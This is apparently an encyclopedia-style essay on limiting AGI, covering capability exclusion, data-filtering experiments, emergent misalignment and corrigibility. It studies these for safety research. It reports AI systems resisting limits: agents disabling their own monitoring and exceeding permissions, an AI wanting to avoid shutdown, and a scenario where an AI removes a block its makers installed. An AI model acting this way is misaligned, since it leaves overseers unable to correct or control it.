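Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim, but expected that most genies worth building couldn't predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He also doubted that a catastrophic mistake would look obvious to the AI. Suppose a person looks inside ten barrels and names the colour of the balls in each, while the AI can't see inside. The person says "red" for the first nine, so the AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but the person can see that its balls are white and finds the prediction absurd. Yudkowsky thought an AI could mispredict human judgements about new kinds of situations in the same way, and considered this the reason to keep people involved.

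Small errors could also accumulate. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make in about one of every hundred rounds of orders. Because the person probably wouldn't make it in any single round, a pseudo-genie that always chose the most likely response would never receive the remark, which could be catastrophic. It could avoid this simple version of the problem by choosing responses at random according to their predicted probabilities, but only if those probabilities were accurate.

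Yudkowsky suspected a deeper disagreement. He compared safe AI to a space shuttle that one faulty seal can destroy, and thought Christiano felt less strongly that minor faults add up to disaster. Christiano thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research.

The pseudo-genie would not help a behaviorist genie, because accurate predictions of people require the detailed models of minds that the behaviorist genie's developers want to exclude. A behaviorist genie would have to consult people every time. That might be acceptable for one pivotal act, but it would be a large disadvantage in everyday work.

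### Whether developers would accept the cost

Christiano raised this problem in a comment on Arbital's page on behaviorist genies, writing that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI failed and either the world was very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group took it over.

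In 2026, two leading companies did make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It took these steps after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model might have a critical level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

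Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

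These decisions show that companies in a close race will give up some time and money for safety, even without an incident. But they are weak evidence against Christiano's objection. After a delay, a company can still train a model with every ability it wanted, whereas a behaviorist genie would permanently lack a detailed understanding of people. Many of the jobs customers pay for depend on that understanding. A project that only wanted to perform a pivotal act could do without those customers but would still have to finish before its rivals.

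### Limited systems instead of AGI

Limited systems wouldn't need to perform a pivotal act if people used them instead of AGI. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers could provide the benefits of general intelligence through a large collection of AI services. Each service would do a bounded job, and some would develop new services. The collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted without any single system being an AGI agent.

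Drexler's main example is an AI translator. It could benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would only have to turn one text into another. Training for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on that job. A separate service would build and improve the translator, so the translator would not need to know how to develop AI. Drexler therefore limits the system's task while leaving its knowledge broad. He also argues that a more capable system is not necessarily more dangerous, because stronger optimization for a bounded task can make a system more focused on that task.

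Drexler concluded that AGI agents would offer no compelling extra value and that developers would have little incentive to build them. If he is right, limiting AI gives up little value, and developers may choose to do it without being forced. But *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as the stated goal of many major AI companies, which were putting vast resources into making their systems more autonomous. Drexler also accepts that AI services could make dangerous AGI agents easier to build, though he hopes that AI security services could contain them. Without such protection, his proposal is open to Yudkowsky's objection that a safe system doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

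Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to use the law to prevent companies from building them. Companies could still build what he calls "Tool AI", such as a very capable system with a narrow purpose or a general one that takes no action by itself. He expects these tools to provide almost everything people want from AGI, including faster medical research.

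Under his proposal, governments would cap the computation that goes into an AI system, initially at 10²⁷ basic arithmetic operations, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote. They would also limit how fast systems could run. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable. This partly answers Christiano's objection, because limiting an AI would make it less capable but also reduce the company's legal risk.

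The caps would become less effective as AI methods improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations would need about 10²⁵ five years later. Aguirre acknowledges that governments might have to lower the caps or replace them with rules based on risk and capability. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that restraint by powerful actors only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

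## Whether abilities can be restricted separately and stay restricted

A behaviorist genie has to be excellent at engineering and poor at understanding people. Developers can build one only if an AI can have the first ability without the second. This limit also has to hold while the AI learns, changes itself or builds other systems.

### Why a general learner is hard to divide

Arbital's Limited AGI entry names the lack of separate modules for cars and planes as an obstacle. An AGI lacks them because it learns about both machines with the same general methods, and much of what it learns about engines, steering or planning a journey applies to both.

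Removing "drive" or "emotion" poses a similar problem. An expected-utility agent does its job by comparing plans, and the same comparison leads it to gather resources, so an agent that didn't compare plans would do nothing. Developers could make the agent less ambitious by changing what it values or stopping its search early, but they would have to design those changes.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the best algorithms for solving the problems people want solved, which are also the ones training finds most easily, work on problems people would rather leave alone too. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every algorithm that drives a red car can drive a blue one. A manufacturer could add a rule that stops the system from starting a blue car, but the system would still have the ability to drive it.

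*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* applies the comparison to whole fields. On the view it describes, developers can't remove an AGI's ability to deceive and plot while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology, because these are the same ability. This goes further than the example supports. A car's colour makes no difference to how it drives, whereas molecules and people differ in almost every detail. The two fields share the work of making plans, noticing obstacles and finding ways around them.

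In an online discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one commenter noted that some human security researchers are brilliant at the mathematics of their field but lack the social knowledge to deceive anyone. The commenter accepted that mathematical and social abilities might merge in a much more intelligent system. Another participant thought the task itself could also require both, since an AI designing a safe successor would need to understand agents and deception as part of the problem.

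### How excluded facts follow from permitted ones

An AI may be able to work out one subject from another, even if the two use different knowledge. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives two puzzles about an AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely.

In one example, the AI has to be very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in a person's basement. Suppose there is a freezer down there. The electricity bill is higher than the appliances upstairs can explain, and the family buys more frozen food than the kitchen can hold. To predict next month's bill, the AI adds an unexplained quantity, which it then finds also helps it predict the shopping. The AI has no entry for "basement" or "freezer", but it uses this quantity as it would use such an entry. Yudkowsky expects many simple attempts at exclusion to fail like this.

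The other puzzle concerns an excellent mathematician that must never know or care whether 333 is prime. Each way of blocking this fact damages some ordinary piece of arithmetic. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a rule taught in schools shows that 3 divides it, and the mathematician would have to avoid using that rule on this number. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111, or else not notice the result. Counting primes would also reveal the answer, because there are 67 primes below 333 and 67 below 334, so 333 can't be one.

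Yudkowsky's puzzles are hard because they demand complete ignorance of one thing and perfect accuracy about everything else. He argues that practical exclusions could be less strict. The developers of a behaviorist genie could accept poor forecasts of traffic and prices, and could let the AI know that people sleep at night, as long as its models of people stayed too crude for manipulation. This seems right, but the developers would have to know how crude the models need to be. Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that the AI would want to keep.

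### AlphaFold as a counterexample

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, shows that a difficult scientific problem doesn't always require a general intelligence. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, an objection he says one hears less since AlphaFold 2. He uses the example to show how much a superintelligence could do, but it also supports the case for limitation, because AlphaFold 2 made this progress without being able to plot against anyone.

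AlphaFold is weaker evidence about whether an AGI's abilities can be separated, because DeepMind built a specialised system from the start rather than restricting a general one. AlphaFold also covers only one step of the work, and people still choose which proteins to study and what to do with the results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's observation that calculators and chess programs already outperform people in narrow domains, and gives his view that the deeper problems arise only with machines general enough to replace humans in all domains.

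AlphaFold is therefore better evidence for Drexler's collection of bounded services than for a Limited AGI. If specialised systems could do every step of an important task, developers wouldn't need to limit a general one. But the red-car argument applies to any step that requires an AI that can move between subjects.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Language models allow a more direct test, since they are general learners. Their developers can remove a subject from the training data and measure what other abilities the model loses.

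In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each. They trained one model on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to a hazardous area of biology. Their strongest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to return harmless documents to a later stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

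The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The restriction withstood more than ten times as much effort to reverse it as restrictions added after training did, and it survived further training on unrelated text. The researchers also tried adding false documents about the excluded subject, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject.

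Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical ability from language models while keeping ability in biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filtered individual tokens from the training data as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French this way, from phrases quoted in English pages. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering reduced medical performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The largest token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

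In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was at predicting correct answers than a model trained on unfiltered text, with 0 meaning no change.

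| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Effort needed to restore medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 20.4 |

Every method harmed performance in biology more than in general subjects, as the basement puzzle would suggest, since biology shares many facts with medicine. The table also shows that a model's poor performance on a subject doesn't reliably indicate how hard the knowledge is to restore. Unlearning after training reduced medical performance the most, but the knowledge was almost as easy to restore as after filtering alone. Even with suppression, restoring the model's ability to predict medical text took less than a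 thousandth of the original training.

Filtering has also worked on protein language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed one class of proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell on that class and stayed nearly the same on the rest, but the restriction did not last.

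In both the medical and the protein experiments, filtering made a bigger difference to larger models. This is encouraging, because a larger model might be better at inferring what was left out. However, the filtered models also improved on the excluded proteins as they grew. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the difference widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the experiments don't show how much a far more capable system could infer.

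Another method tries to create the separate modules that a general learner lacks. During training, developers steer the knowledge of one subject into a small set of parameters, which they can later delete. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run could then produce two models, one with the sensitive knowledge for trusted users and one without it. If the method works at scale, the entry's point about modules will describe only the default for AGIs, which developers will have some power to change.

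### Missing facts and missing reasoning ability

The filtered models lacked facts, but they could still reason about the excluded subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A limited AI that can search the internet, consult a library or question its users could therefore recover much of what its developers left out.

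O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. For a Limited AGI, operators could supply the facts needed for each task and withdraw them afterwards. This would be close to whitelisting, although the operators would have to control every source of information.

An AI that can experiment may be able to learn a subject without a source to learn it from. *AGI Ruin* opens with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Go is unusually easy to learn this way because it has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Medicine would be much harder, but mathematics and computer security are closer to Go because an AI can check many of its own results.

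Rathi and Radford found more hopeful evidence that abilities can be separated. Their models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though they had less medical knowledge. A limited AI would need a similar ability to recognise that a subject is off limits without knowing much about it.

These experiments show that developers can restrict knowledge of a subject to a useful degree, though this also weakens some knowledge of related subjects. None of the experiments removed a way of reasoning, such as the ability to plan around an obstacle. The red-car argument is mainly about methods that work in many subjects, so it remains largely untested.

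### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers might instead train an AI to behave in a limited way in one area, but training on one kind of behaviour can change many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to put security flaws into computer code without telling the user. When they then asked it about subjects unrelated to code, it was misaligned across a broad range of them, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

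In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of this effect, which experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict. They found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one subject, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. An earlier account, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that they produced the narrow version by penalising the model for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. One commenter on that account suggested that a general change of personality is simpler to learn than a rule that depends on the input.

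Without such a penalty, the broad effect is hard to avoid. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 training schedules on one model and one subject, and none improved the model's general behaviour without making it learn the narrow task less well. Removing a behaviour can also have broad effects. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues) found that models trained to stop refusing requests in one subject could become misaligned in others.

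A critic of the research argued that misalignment spreads only weakly to very different subjects, and that the stronger results come from models answering various requests for advice. The experiments changed models' behaviour but didn't test their abilities. They bear on Limited AGI because training an AI not to think about its operators also means training a behaviour, and the AI might learn something broader, such as concealing what it thinks about. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues suggests that developers can keep a change narrow, but only if they check the other areas where it might spread.

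### Why an AI might restore a lost ability

Suppose an AI has to deliver a parcel by one of two roads, and officials have closed one of them. Its developers don't let it model the officials, so it gives each road a 50% chance of being open. Whichever road it picks, it expects to succeed half the time. If it could predict the officials' decision perfectly, it would always succeed. Decision theory has a general version of this result for an ideal agent that can learn a fact at no cost:

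expected utility of choosing after learning the fact ≥ expected utility of choosing before

Learning a fact does not improve an agent's expected results if the fact could never change its choice. An AI therefore has no reason to recover knowledge that is irrelevant to its task, so the restriction works best for tasks that really are separate from the excluded subject. But an AI that maximizes can often find some small improvement that the excluded knowledge would allow, which gives it a reason to get around the limit. Mild optimization would help, because an AI satisfied with an adequate plan may have no use for the improvement.

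The problem becomes more serious if the AI can modify itself or build a successor. It will choose a design that serves its current goals and treat any limit that doesn't serve them as a defect to repair. Yudkowsky (2016) concludes in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* that anyone who wants to limit an AGI's abilities also has to remove its incentive to improve itself. Otherwise, the AI would prefer different code from the code it has, and the developers' only defence would be a barrier that the AI has an incentive to defeat. A limit will therefore last only if the AI would keep it when given the choice.

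Some philosophers doubt that the incentive is so general. *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine an agent with random desires. It finds that such an agent tends to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but it finds no general tendency towards self-improvement or gaining resources. A critic replied that the models include no actions resembling self-improvement or gaining resources, so they can't show that agents wouldn't favour them. The tendency to keep choices open is a problem even without the others, since many limits work by removing choices.

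The legal scholar Peter Salib gives a different reason for doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), where he argues that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. An AI that makes paper clips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger AI might then take apart the first one's hardware. Even a copy with the same goal could be a rival if each AI counted only the paper clips it made itself. Salib expects an AI of roughly human ability to recognise this danger before it can solve the problem, and so to avoid improving itself until it knows how to align the result.

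Salib's argument gives an AI a plausible reason to be cautious about building a successor. It applies less well to an AI that only recovers some missing facts or gains access to a tool, since neither requires creating a rival. Limits could also weaken the argument, because an AI whose developers have kept it from thinking about minds and AI design might not recognise the danger.

Evidence from current models is mixed. Arbital predicted that an AI would by default want to prevent its shutdown once it understood that it runs on a computer that people can turn off. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to understand this, but doubted that anyone expected it to hack Anthropic to avoid being retired. But ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their permissions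 in two cases. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it couldn't yet explain the behavior satisfactorily.

### Whether an AI would remove a block it noticed

The LessWrong post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that an AI could have a reason to remove a limit even if it cared about its makers. Some alignment researchers worry that an AI could be influenced just by reasoning about distant superintelligences and what they want from it. Yudkowsky had suggested preventing the first limited systems from thinking about such superintelligences.

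In the post's scenario, an AI with a small task reads a science fiction story in which hackers suspect that their opponent is not from Earth. It starts to wonder whether its own makers are who they seem to be. When it tries to think about distant superintelligences, it notices a block. Its makers may have installed the block to protect it, or an alien intelligence may have installed it while impersonating them. Because the AI wants to serve its real makers, it feels obliged to remove the block and find out which is true.

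The author admits that this is only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. By the time the AI finds the block, it has already begun to think about the excluded subject, so the exclusion has partly failed. It can also read fiction freely and change its own design, and a more tightly limited AI could do neither. The author suggests instead making the AI able to resist such influence, but has no idea how to do this.

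A simpler part of the argument doesn't depend on aliens. An AI that detects a gap in its own thinking and doesn't know why it is there may reasonably treat the gap as a fault. A limit is more likely to last if the AI never notices it, or understands and agrees with the reason for it.

### An AI that understands why its makers want limits

This kind of agreement is the goal of the hard problem of corrigibility. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that reasons about itself as its programmers do. Like them, the AI would think that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that doing large or strange things without asking would be dangerous. If its calculations strongly favoured some action, it would consider that the calculations might be wrong and let the programmers check them.

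Making the AI uncertain about its goal isn't enough. A simple AI of this kind averages over the goals it might have and maximizes the average without consulting anyone. If its developers tell it that the right goal depends on what the programmers want, a sufficiently advanced AI might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, and then keep maximizing. The AI also has to allow that its whole account of how to learn from people may be mistaken.

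Yudkowsky is hopeful because this attitude may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. Aliens building an AI would want the same attitude from it, and so would an AI building another AI. An AI might learn it by imagining that it is an error-prone builder of an assistant and asking how it would want the assistant to behave. It would probably want the assistant to have limited abilities. If it then applied this reasoning to itself, it would have a reason to preserve its own limits when it changed its code or built a successor.

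Nobody has found a formal version of this core. Developers might train an AI to have the attitude without a formal version, but they would struggle to test it. The AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reach different conclusions when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Arbital therefore recommends the attitude only as a second line of defence, alongside specific measures such as a suspend button that the AI would want to keep.

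The researcher Max Harms more recently proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, because a second goal, such as curing cancer, would give the AI reasons to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he nevertheless called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow down research on AI capabilities.
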